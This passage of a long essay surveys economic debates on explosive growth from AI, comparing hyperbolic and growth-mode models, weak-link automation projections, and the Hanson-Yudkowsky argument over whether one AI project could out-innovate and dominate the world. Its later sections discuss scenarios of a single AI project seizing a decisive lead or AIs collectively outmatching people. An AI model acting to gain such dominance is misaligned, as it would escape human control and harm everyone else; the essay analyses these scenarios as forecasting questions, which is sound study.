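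This accounts for the lack of acceleration since the 1960s, but not for the jump in the nineteenth century. It also fits the American record poorly. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman admits that economists have no simple theory of why growth has been so steady. Their standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate. If all the inputs depend on output, growth in these models typically either explodes or dies away. This is also a problem for Hanson, whose modes require growth to stay steady for thousands of years.

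### Garfinkel's objection

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) challenged the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Garfinkel agreed that the growth rate rose around the Industrial Revolution, but pointed out that this rise alone is enough to produce a result like Kremer's. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% afterwards, fitting the equation to that history would give a B well above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once.

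The same problem arises with a regular series of modes. If each mode lasts N doublings and the next is F times as fast, growth speeds up F-fold while the economy grows 2^N-fold, so the average exponent B is log₂(F)/N. Hanson's ranges of 60- to 250-fold speed-ups and seven to ten doublings per mode give a B between 0.6 and 1.1, close to the range between Roodman's estimate and Kremer's. A value of B for the whole of history is therefore very weak evidence about whether the acceleration came in steps.

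Only data on growth before industrialization can distinguish the two views. When Garfinkel fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with plain exponential growth. Giving longer periods more weight made B significantly greater than zero, but mainly because of one period, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis. A growth rate proportional to size means a B of 1, but any B above zero leads to infinity in finite time. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important hypothesis. Roodman also objected that judging which curve fits better requires stating how the errors behave, and noted that Kremer had tested the errors in his model. Both points are fair, but they don't show that B was above zero before 1700, since Garfinkel's range for that period includes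 zero.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the discussion below the post. He argued that growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few exponentials fit this period badly. Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take a few centuries. The one-off introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised the Old World's population at about that time.

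Garfinkel found that most prominent economic historians treat the Industrial Revolution as a break. It began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, is usually thought to have made little technological progress in the same period. This seems to be evidence against a theory in which people are the source of ideas. Christiano regarded Britain's lead as noise, since random shocks in a model like Roodman's can move a take-off by about 500 years. He may be right, but a theory that allows for so much noise is very hard to test when there is only one world history to compare it with.

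Christiano was more willing to accept a jump at the start of farming. If total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, the growth rate can change quite suddenly when farmed food overtakes found food. This is essentially Hanson's sum of exponentials.

### How good the numbers are

According to Garfinkel, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The figure for the year 1 matters most, because it determines whether growth appears to have sped up between the spread of farming and the beginnings of industry. Kremer uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's estimate in his main series, but his appendix also gives estimates by Edward Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand. The table below combines each of these four estimates with Kremer's main figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500.

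| Population around the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million (Deevey) | 1,980 years | 900 years |
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 256 million (Clark) | 1,670 years | 2,050 years |
| 300 million (Durand) | 1,610 years | 2,990 years |

Growth accelerated under the first two estimates but slowed under the other two, so the best evidence for continuous acceleration during the farming era depends on which scholar's guess one prefers.

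World product adds little independent information, because estimates for the period before about 1800 mostly reflect population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that better technology before industry led to larger populations but not much richer ones, which makes population a reasonable stand-in for output. The income estimates are also uncertain. De Long's method shows income per person rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later figures show it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman's series shows income falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

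These weaknesses also affect the graphs that made the continuous view popular. The blog post *1960* described economic progress as a nearly perfect straight line that had always pointed to the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in De Long's data. If extended, the growth trend from the years 0 to 500 would reach infinity between 1700 and 2000, and the trend from 500 to 1000 would reach it around 2100. But De Long had calculated ancient incomes from population growth, so his method created part of the pattern.

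Revisions to the ancient series have so far made little difference. A synthesis of population estimates published in 2017 for climate research mostly fills gaps between older figures, and the Maddison Project's new incomes for Western Europe did not come with new world totals. Roodman tested much larger changes by raising or lowering all his figures by their estimated uncertainty, which is close to zero for recent years and a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date of infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. The date therefore hardly depends on the ancient figures, but because he moved them all in the same direction, he didn't test the shape of growth within the farming era. A firm estimate for the year 1 would matter far more to the choice between the two views.

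### Comparing the fits

Hanson's four exponentials fitted the data much more closely than his best hyperbola, with an average error of 1.8% against 10%, but they had five or six more adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to correct for this, applies a penalty of about four points per extra parameter when there are 54 observations. The exponentials would lose 20 to 24 points for their extra parameters but gain about 185 for their smaller errors, so they would still score much better than the hyperbola.

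The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not. Hanson attributed the main errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Only about 8 to 24 of these fit in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC, and the more than twenty observations since 1600 might all fall within one. A model with eight adjustable parameters can match so few fluctuations quite closely whether or not the modes are real.

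Hanson's comparison is also unfair to the hyperbola because it fits curves to the level of output. After a plague, the economy may stay behind its old path for centuries, and this method counts a new error at every later date. Roodman's method predicts each observation from the one before, so it counts the plague only once. A fair comparison would also let shocks carry forward in the model of growth modes. Roodman said in 2020 that he was interested in building such a model, but had seen no simple set of equations that makes growth accelerate in episodes.

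### What archaeology adds

Hanson's archaeological test in *Testing My Growth Model* does not rely on estimates of world product. It checks whether the change to farming was smooth and whether there was no revolution 50,000 years ago. In 2000 the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had already argued that modern behaviour goes back some 300,000 years in Africa. According to the report in *Science* that Hanson cites, many archaeologists now attribute apparent revolutions to gaps in the record, or to people responding to new conditions with abilities they already had.

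Other research also gives little support to a revolution 50,000 years ago. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* calls it controversial to claim that modern human brains are only 40,000 years old, and describes extremely slow progress for most of the 200,000 years of anatomically modern humans. Roodman starts his preferred series in 10,000 BC partly because he thinks language appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and changed how ideas spread. If there was no such break, he has less reason to leave out the earlier data. When he includes that data, the model implies a 98% chance that humanity would never take off.

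The evidence on farming fits Hanson's account less well. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting remains, such as bones and charcoal, that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period. Most of the regional studies Garfinkel examined show a short, steep rise in population, which the studies often link to intensive farming. In many regions, the population then levelled off or fell. This looks like a sudden change followed by a plateau, which neither smooth acceleration nor a steady farming mode predicts. However, regions changed at different times, so the world total could still have risen smoothly.

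Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for this purpose. Christiano suspected that researchers date the start of intensive farming by looking for the rise in population, in which case the link between the two proves nothing. When people change how they live, they also leave different remains, which can look like a change in population.

### A jump or a resumption

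Neither view implies that growth will stay as it is. AI Impacts concluded that history is at least consistent with extreme increases in growth, although it was unsure how much weight to give the long trend relative to the recent slowdown. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls continuous acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the record. He thinks separate modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century, and that the truth may be a mixture of the two views.

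Roodman adds that an endless series of modes would also reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the last. The industrial mode, with a doubling time of 15 years, would last 120 years, the next mode less than ten months, and the one after that about two days. All the modes after industry would together take less than a year.

The views differ more about what people would see before growth speeds up. For Hanson, a steady growth rate is normal until shortly before a jump. In his gentle example, annual growth rises from 8% to 500% in four years. On a hyperbolic path with Roodman's B of 0.55, growth would take more than 30 years to rise from today's 3% to 8%, then about 23 years to reach 500%. That would give governments decades of rising growth in which to respond.

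That longer warning depends on the old feedback loop resuming at its old speed. For most of history the loop worked through births, and children take many years to become workers and inventors. If machines make up for the missing population growth, the economy can add workers as fast as it can build or copy machines. In the equation, s would rise, and growth could jump even though its basic cause had not changed.

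Christiano described how this might happen. An automated part of the economy doubles every year or two while it is still too small to affect the total. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about ten. He doubted this would be abrupt enough to meet his definition of a fast takeoff, but in figures for world product alone, the beginning would look much like one of Hanson's transitions.

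## The view that bottlenecks will keep growth ordinary

Some economists doubt that a fast-growing automated sector, like the one in Christiano's example, would keep a large share of the economy. When an industry improves quickly, its prices fall, and unless people buy far more of its products, they spend a smaller share of their income on them. The whole economy then grows about as fast as output from the tasks that haven't been sped up. Economists who emphasise these bottlenecks expect growth to stay close to normal for decades, even if AI becomes extremely capable.

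Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that bottlenecks will keep growth ordinary. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. In an example quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he notes that a desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

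### What free tasks are worth

Weak-link models use the same CES combination with which Hanson joined farming and industry,

Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

but they make the power a negative. Here x and y are the outputs of two groups of tasks. With a positive power, the faster-growing group comes to dominate the total. With a negative power, the slower one does. Suppose a is −1 and each group produces 100, so that Y is 50. If y becomes infinite, Y rises to 100 and stops there, because it cannot exceed x.

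Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It equals 1/(1 − a), so a power of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5. Tasks with an elasticity below one are complements. If some tasks become free and unlimited while nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of all spending that went to those tasks beforehand. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, which leaves 1/(1 − s).

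| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% higher | 2% higher | 6% higher |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also consider an AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, such an AI would raise output by less than a fifth.

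That last figure is probably too low, because the formula keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the displaced office workers never took other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, even with no new machines. Binder's claim that output could grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people depends on workers moving in this way. The table is therefore a guide to the first effects of automation, before people and investment move to the tasks that remain scarce.

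### Evidence that tasks are complements

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, information's share of the economy should keep growing as computing gets cheaper, and productivity growth should rise. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

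In a newer version of one such test, Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, although the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Prices fell faster than use grew, as we would expect if tasks are complements. This is good evidence about computers as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that can do other kinds of work can be put to new uses as the old ones become saturated.

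The other evidence is indirect. A review of studies on how easily machinery replaces labour found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but note that some estimates based on occupations exceed one. If the elasticity between tasks is above one, no task is essential and the argument from weak links fails.

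### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to American growth, then extended the process into the future. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines become cheaper than people at doing it. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

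To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks that were essential in each industry both in the past and today, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

From these figures and official data, Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. The tasks machines already did would have made up a shrinking share of the economy as machines improved, but automation kept adding new tasks to that group. The two effects roughly balanced,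 which explains how growth could stay near 2% through a century of major inventions.

The weakest part of the study is its measurement of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also describe all their numbers as preliminary.

### Slow growth, then three different futures

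To make their projections, Jones and Tonetti added research to their model. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people slightly. Better machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. In the main version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950.

Growth in income per person then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti were slightly more optimistic in an earlier version, from January 2026, where they put the gain at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

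The long run depends on the last few tasks.

| What happens to the tasks people do | Eventual growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Accelerates without limit |
| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | About 19% a year |
| People always do 3% of tasks | About 0.5% a year |

The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from the next few decades of growth figures which path the economy was on. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave on the January version, put infinite income under full automation about two centuries away.

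Jones and Tonetti treat the middle case as their baseline, and its growth is hardly ordinary. At 19% a year, income doubles every four years. The economy would take a very long time to reach this rate but would then stay there, which would make it a growth mode in Hanson's sense, about nine times as fast as the present one.

Whether the baseline explodes depends on a measure of increasing returns, Φ, which compares the strength of the loop from ideas to output and back with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Above one, growth accelerates without limit. With the historical figures,

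Φ = 1/3 × [0.5 + 4.13 × k/(1 − k)]

where k is the share of income that eventually goes to the owners of machines and other capital. The factor of a third reflects how hard ideas are to find. The 0.5 and the 4.13 measure how much ideas improve people and machines. Jones and Tonetti put k at about 36%, which makes Φ 0.95. At 38% it would exceed one, and in the January version it did exceed one. So the forecast for the next few decades survived the revision almost unchanged, while the forecast for the long run switched from explosion to steady growth.

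They also ran a version in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly". In his newer slides, from May 2026, growth reaches 13% in this version, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere".

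In this version, the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are best read as time elapsed since machines everywhere start improving like computers. The explosion comes about 40 years after that point. Jones and Tonetti attribute the long wait to weak links. Φ is 2.06 here, and substituting Φ − 1 for B in the formula for the time left on Roodman's curve gives 23 years. This only roughly approximates the same transition, because the formula has one growing quantity and the full model has two.

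### What the projections leave out

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, research improves all tasks at once, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to direct it at the tasks holding them back. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Its parameters come from decades in which people did the research, so they may change when AI does it. Yudkowsky made the same objection to extrapolating growth rates.

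Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input beside people and machines. This matters less than it seems, because a digital worker is already a machine that can do a person's task, although the model doesn't account for the fact that software can be far cheaper to copy than the average machine. The first objection is more serious, because scarce tasks earn high returns in a weak-link economy. The worse a bottleneck becomes, the more a company can earn by removing it.

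Forecasts over shorter periods avoid some of these problems but differ just as widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues put such views into one model of the American economy up to 2030. Korinek has worked on models of explosive growth and Jones on weak links, so the model helps show how much the two approaches differ under the same assumptions. In the model, AI takes over cognitive tasks but not physical ones. In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the middle scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where output is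 growing by 15% a year and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. But their model can produce 15% growth by 2030 even though its tasks are complements and its robots do not improve quickly, so weak links alone do not guarantee ordinary growth. Growth differs between the scenarios mostly because of the speed of automation. AI's contribution to new ideas remains small in all three, because research still depends on physical work and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

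### When feedback overcomes bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth accelerates if β, the returns to scale in production, is above 0.68. Suppose AI can replace every worker, so that investment can increase all the inputs to production. Doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^β if technology is unchanged. Doubling research as well eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Output therefore more than doubles if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which gives the threshold of 0.68. If a second identical set of factories and workers would produce as much as the first, β is 1 and output rises 2.5-fold.

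In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. Many of the objections are not quantified. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, for instance, but they rule out explosive growth only if they bind before the economy has grown very much. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation seemed a stronger obstacle, though a lasting slowdown would usually need worldwide coordination.

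Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to many fields of research that help one another. Better software, for example, helps design better chips, which in turn help develop software. Automation strengthens both this technological loop and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither could alone.

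In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The effects would be undramatic at first. On a hyperbolic path that ends in six years, the growth rate doubles over the first three years and again over the next 18 months, and most of the increase comes in the final weeks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and much of Jones's doubt is about whether it will be met.

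The same condition applies inside AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that make AI researchers more capable from those that let the same computers run more of them. Without the second kind, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain even steady exponential progress as ideas get harder to find. Progress also slows if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because people then become the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would face this limit too, unless it could soon do every part of the research itself.

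### Where the models part

The two camps make nearly the same assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, research has to increase eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure implies slightly less than ninefold. Both pairs took their numbers from the same 2020 study of the productivity of past human research. Davidson and colleagues differ mainly by giving software its own, much faster feedback loop.

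How easily tasks can substitute for one another strongly affects the size of the first gains, but has less effect on whether growth eventually explodes. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which each use of a machine produces data that help automate other tasks. In the model, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data do not wear out, and they improve automated tasks and help automate new ones. For a while, though, machines may quickly take over a few industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

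Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument for explosive growth is that fast automation can produce a boom before every task is automated. Suppose free tasks go from half of spending to 95% in ten years. By the simple formula, output rises tenfold, or 26% a year, with an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 10% a year with an elasticity of 0.3. If the same change took a century, it would add only one or two percentage points to annual growth.

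The remaining question is whether, and when, machines can do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, written by an investor, predicts that AI will outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. The investor reads the slower projections as putting general-purpose robots in the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference in dates explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

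His exceptions are important because a task limits growth only if other production depends on it, or if people spend so much on it that it becomes a large part of the total. An economy can expand without automating football, and a family's preference for a human carer does not stop steel production from doubling. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that checking machines' work could be a more persistent bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold back growth. Such a bottleneck could stop an explosion but still allow a very large rise in output. By the formula, removing the limits on tasks that account for 99% of spending would raise output about sevenfold at an elasticity of 0.3, and a hundredfold at 0.5.

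Land and natural resources are different because automation cannot increase their supply. They limit how large an economy can become, and could slow its growth long before it reaches that limit, but they do not hold growth at 2% until then. Weak links that consist of human labour can, because the population grows slowly however much anyone invests. Once machines take over the last of those tasks, investment can increase every kind of work, and the conditions for explosive growth return. Hanson, who also thought of most tasks as complements, expected many of them to be automated at about the same time, while Jones and Tonetti expect a long tail of tasks to be automated later.

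Jones warns that AI may become dangerous before every task is automated. A weak link delays the gains because every part of a process has to work, but for the same reason, breaking one part can ruin the whole process. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory decades before it visibly affected the growth rate.

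## Whether the gains stay in one project or spread

The harm Jones warns about requires only one capable AI in the wrong hands. A local explosion requires more, because a project that starts very small has to grow faster than everyone else for long enough to catch up in size.

Suppose a project has a millionth of the capacity of the rest of the world, where capacity means the ability to produce and invent things. A million is about 2^20, so the project has to double about 20 more times than the world does before it catches up. If the project starts at a fraction f of the world's capacity and doubles every P years, while the world doubles every W years, then

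time to catch up = log₂(1/f) / (1/P − 1/W)

| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Project catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | about 600 years |
| Year | 15 years | 21 years |
| Week | 15 years | 20 weeks |
| Half-month | Month | 20 months |
| Month | Month | Never |

Whether the project catches up depends on how much faster it grows than the world, however fast both grow. In the last row, everyone grows at the rate Hanson forecasts, so the project remains a millionth of the world's size.

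Starting size has a limited effect, since starting with a thousandth instead of a millionth only halves the time. But Yudkowsky suspected that a project might need hardly any doublings, because few people work on the problems that matter, they duplicate much of one another's work, and their brains are slow. After allowing for this, he thought a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to those problems. Nobody can check this without knowing how much useful work a brain gets out of each calculation.

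The formula treats the two growth rates as independent, but they are not. A project buys chips and electricity from the rest of the world, and the rest of the world can copy what the project discovers. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anything could keep the project growing faster than the rest of the world for 20 doublings.

### Who gained from earlier transitions

Hanson's first argument was historical. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that whoever started a new growth mode gained an advantage over everyone else, but that this advantage shrank with each new mode. He suggested three reasons for the decline.

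One is that the economy has come to double in fewer generations. If a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, the leaders have fewer generations to outbreed their rivals. By his growth figures, assuming 25-year generations, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and takes less than one under industry.

Another reason the gains may spread is that information now travels more easily. An animal can pass a useful gene only to its descendants, so the gene spreads as they displace other animals. A better plough can spread without one family displacing another, because farmers can copy their neighbours.

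Hanson also argued that interdependent groups find it harder to displace one another. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained considerably more relative to outsiders, so Hanson treated it as the unit that industrialised. He expected the group that shares the gains to grow as the world becomes interdependent on a larger scale.

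The sequence of past transitions fits this fairly well. Humans outlasted every other human-like species. Farming began independently in several regions, and although farmers pushed many hunters off their land, other hunters took up farming. Industry reached Britain's neighbours within a few generations and much of Asia later. But these are only three cases, and they involve quite different kinds of gain: the survival of a species, the spread of a way of life and the relative wealth of nations. Hanson expected "moderate" inequality next time, but people in the many countries that Europeans colonised would not have described the inequality of the industrial transition as moderate.

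Where knowledge did not spread, the leaders gained a large advantage. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had about 13 times as many people per square kilometre as the Americas after some 10,000 years of separation. The advantage of first movers may therefore have shrunk mostly because contact improved. If so, it could grow again with a technology that outsiders cannot easily examine.

A reader of Hanson's post objected at the time that rivals can usually work out how a farming method or an industrial machine operates, whereas an AI whose code stays on its owner's server is extremely hard to reverse-engineer. Hanson acknowledged that his point about generations was sensitive to changes in generation times, so it is also doubtful when the workers are programs. If copying a program takes an hour, an economy that doubles every month goes through about 730 generations per doubling.

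### How one project could out-innovate the world

Hanson returned to the question in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He still could not see how a single project that would lose to one person with ordinary tools could overpower the world within weeks.

Hanson defined intelligence as average ability across many kinds of mental task. Brains have this ability because evolution has given them a large stock of specialised modules, and most tasks use many of them together. Programmers have been building comparable libraries of software for seventy years. A system that innovates well across a wide range of subjects would need thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson thought building those modules would take far more innovation than projects the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

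The rest of the world is also trying to improve software. A team that finds an improvement usually sells it, which funds the team's next project and helps other teams with theirs. A secretive project would keep its discoveries from rivals but give up the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson accepted that better software might make further improvements easier to find. But if it helps outsiders almost as much as it helps the project, both growth rates in the formula rise and little gap remains between them.

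He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval misunderstanding of industry. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that industry was coming and involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places.

One reader replied that big changes often come from a new way of organising things that already exist. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in his hospital by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed world trade by making the shipping container the standard unit of transport. Both examples show that a single insight can have enormous effects, but they give little support to the case for a local explosion. Containers changed the world because ports and shipping companies everywhere adopted them, so the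 gains were not confined to McLean's company.

Hanson allowed for one kind of sudden gain. A brain emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first one that works fully might move a great deal of mental ability from people to machines at once. Trained models have been useful and on sale at every stage of their improvement, which makes such a jump less likely.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson described how a local explosion would have to happen. A small team finds a big innovation in AI software design, which quickly leads to several more. The team and its AI then become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, stealing resources, or both, even as everyone else innovates and guards against theft. Hanson compares this scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic and gives fifteen arguments against it in a single sentence. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in *Hanson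 on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

Some of the fifteen are about the history of AI. Hanson wrote that the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that new designs were increasingly rare, and that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Others are about research in general, which he thought was only somewhat underfunded and did not depend on a few geniuses. The largest group is about brains. Human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and Hanson thought humans had beaten other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. A small difference in brains could have produced that advantage if sharing works only above some threshold.

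A reader complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than he asserts, and Muehlhauser agreed. The argument from sharing can also support the view that gains stay in one project, because thousands of copies of one AI can share what they learn only with one another, so the project could have something like its own culture.

The claim that design hardly matters now looks wrong. The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, greatly expanded what AI could do. But because they published it, nearly every developer now uses it. Hanson seems to have been right that such an innovation would spread, but to have underestimated how much it could achieve.

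### Why leading countries do not run away

Yudkowsky asked in 2013 why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, given that knowledge helps people find more knowledge. He answered that knowledge spreads across borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to the chimpanzee population. An AI's improvements to its own code might stay within that AI in the same way.

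He described two extremes and expected something closer to the local one.

| | Gains stay local | Gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So varied that an improvement to one AI is useless to another | Similar enough for developers to trade improvements |
| Projects | Few, and secretive | Many, and most sell or publish what they find |
| Main source of an AI's improvement | Its own changes to itself | The rest of the economy and published research |
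| Effect of a small lead | A late jump in ability turns a lead of days into a huge advantage | Rivals reach each new ability at nearly the same time |
| Those who fall behind | The leader can restrain them or shut them down | They catch up cheaply |

Yudkowsky pointed out that these conditions need not go together, and that a large enough return to self-improvement would override the others. If some trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else would find it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. He did not think anything so extreme was plausible, but he favored the local scenario mainly because he expected high returns, and less because of the variety of AI designs in use at the time.

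He also conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared techniques. This, together with Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike, made him take the second scenario more seriously, though he called it only "not completely unthinkable".

Even if the gains spread, they might reach only machines. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so Yudkowsky compared people in the second scenario to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson expected people to share in the growth through the land and businesses they own, but this wouldn't improve their own abilities. AIs together could therefore far outmatch people even if no single AI dominates.

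### Scoring the predictions

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blogger searched the debate's e-book about fifteen years after the debate began for predictions that events had tested, and found five that seemed fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Nearer to the truth | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Neither |
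| Would emulations or other AI come first? | Yudkowsky, who expected other AI | Slightly favours spreading, since a working emulation could bring a sudden gain |
| Could different AIs easily exchange what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought so, but readers disagree | Spreading |
| Would an improvement to one project help others? | Hanson, who thought so | Spreading |
| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who stressed hardware | Spreading, at least beyond a small team |

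The third result is the most disputed. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts and in effect think in different languages. The blogger objected that developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks for new purposes, and can even merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. One commenter replied that the averaging depends on how image generators work, and that no one can improve a language model by giving it access to the inner workings of another. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, which would be surprising if Hanson were right.

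These objections count against Hanson's picture of AIs trading modules, but they matter less to whether the gains stay in one project. A rival can catch up without access to a leading model's internals, by adopting the same published methods or, as the first commenter noted, by training a new model on the leading model's outputs.

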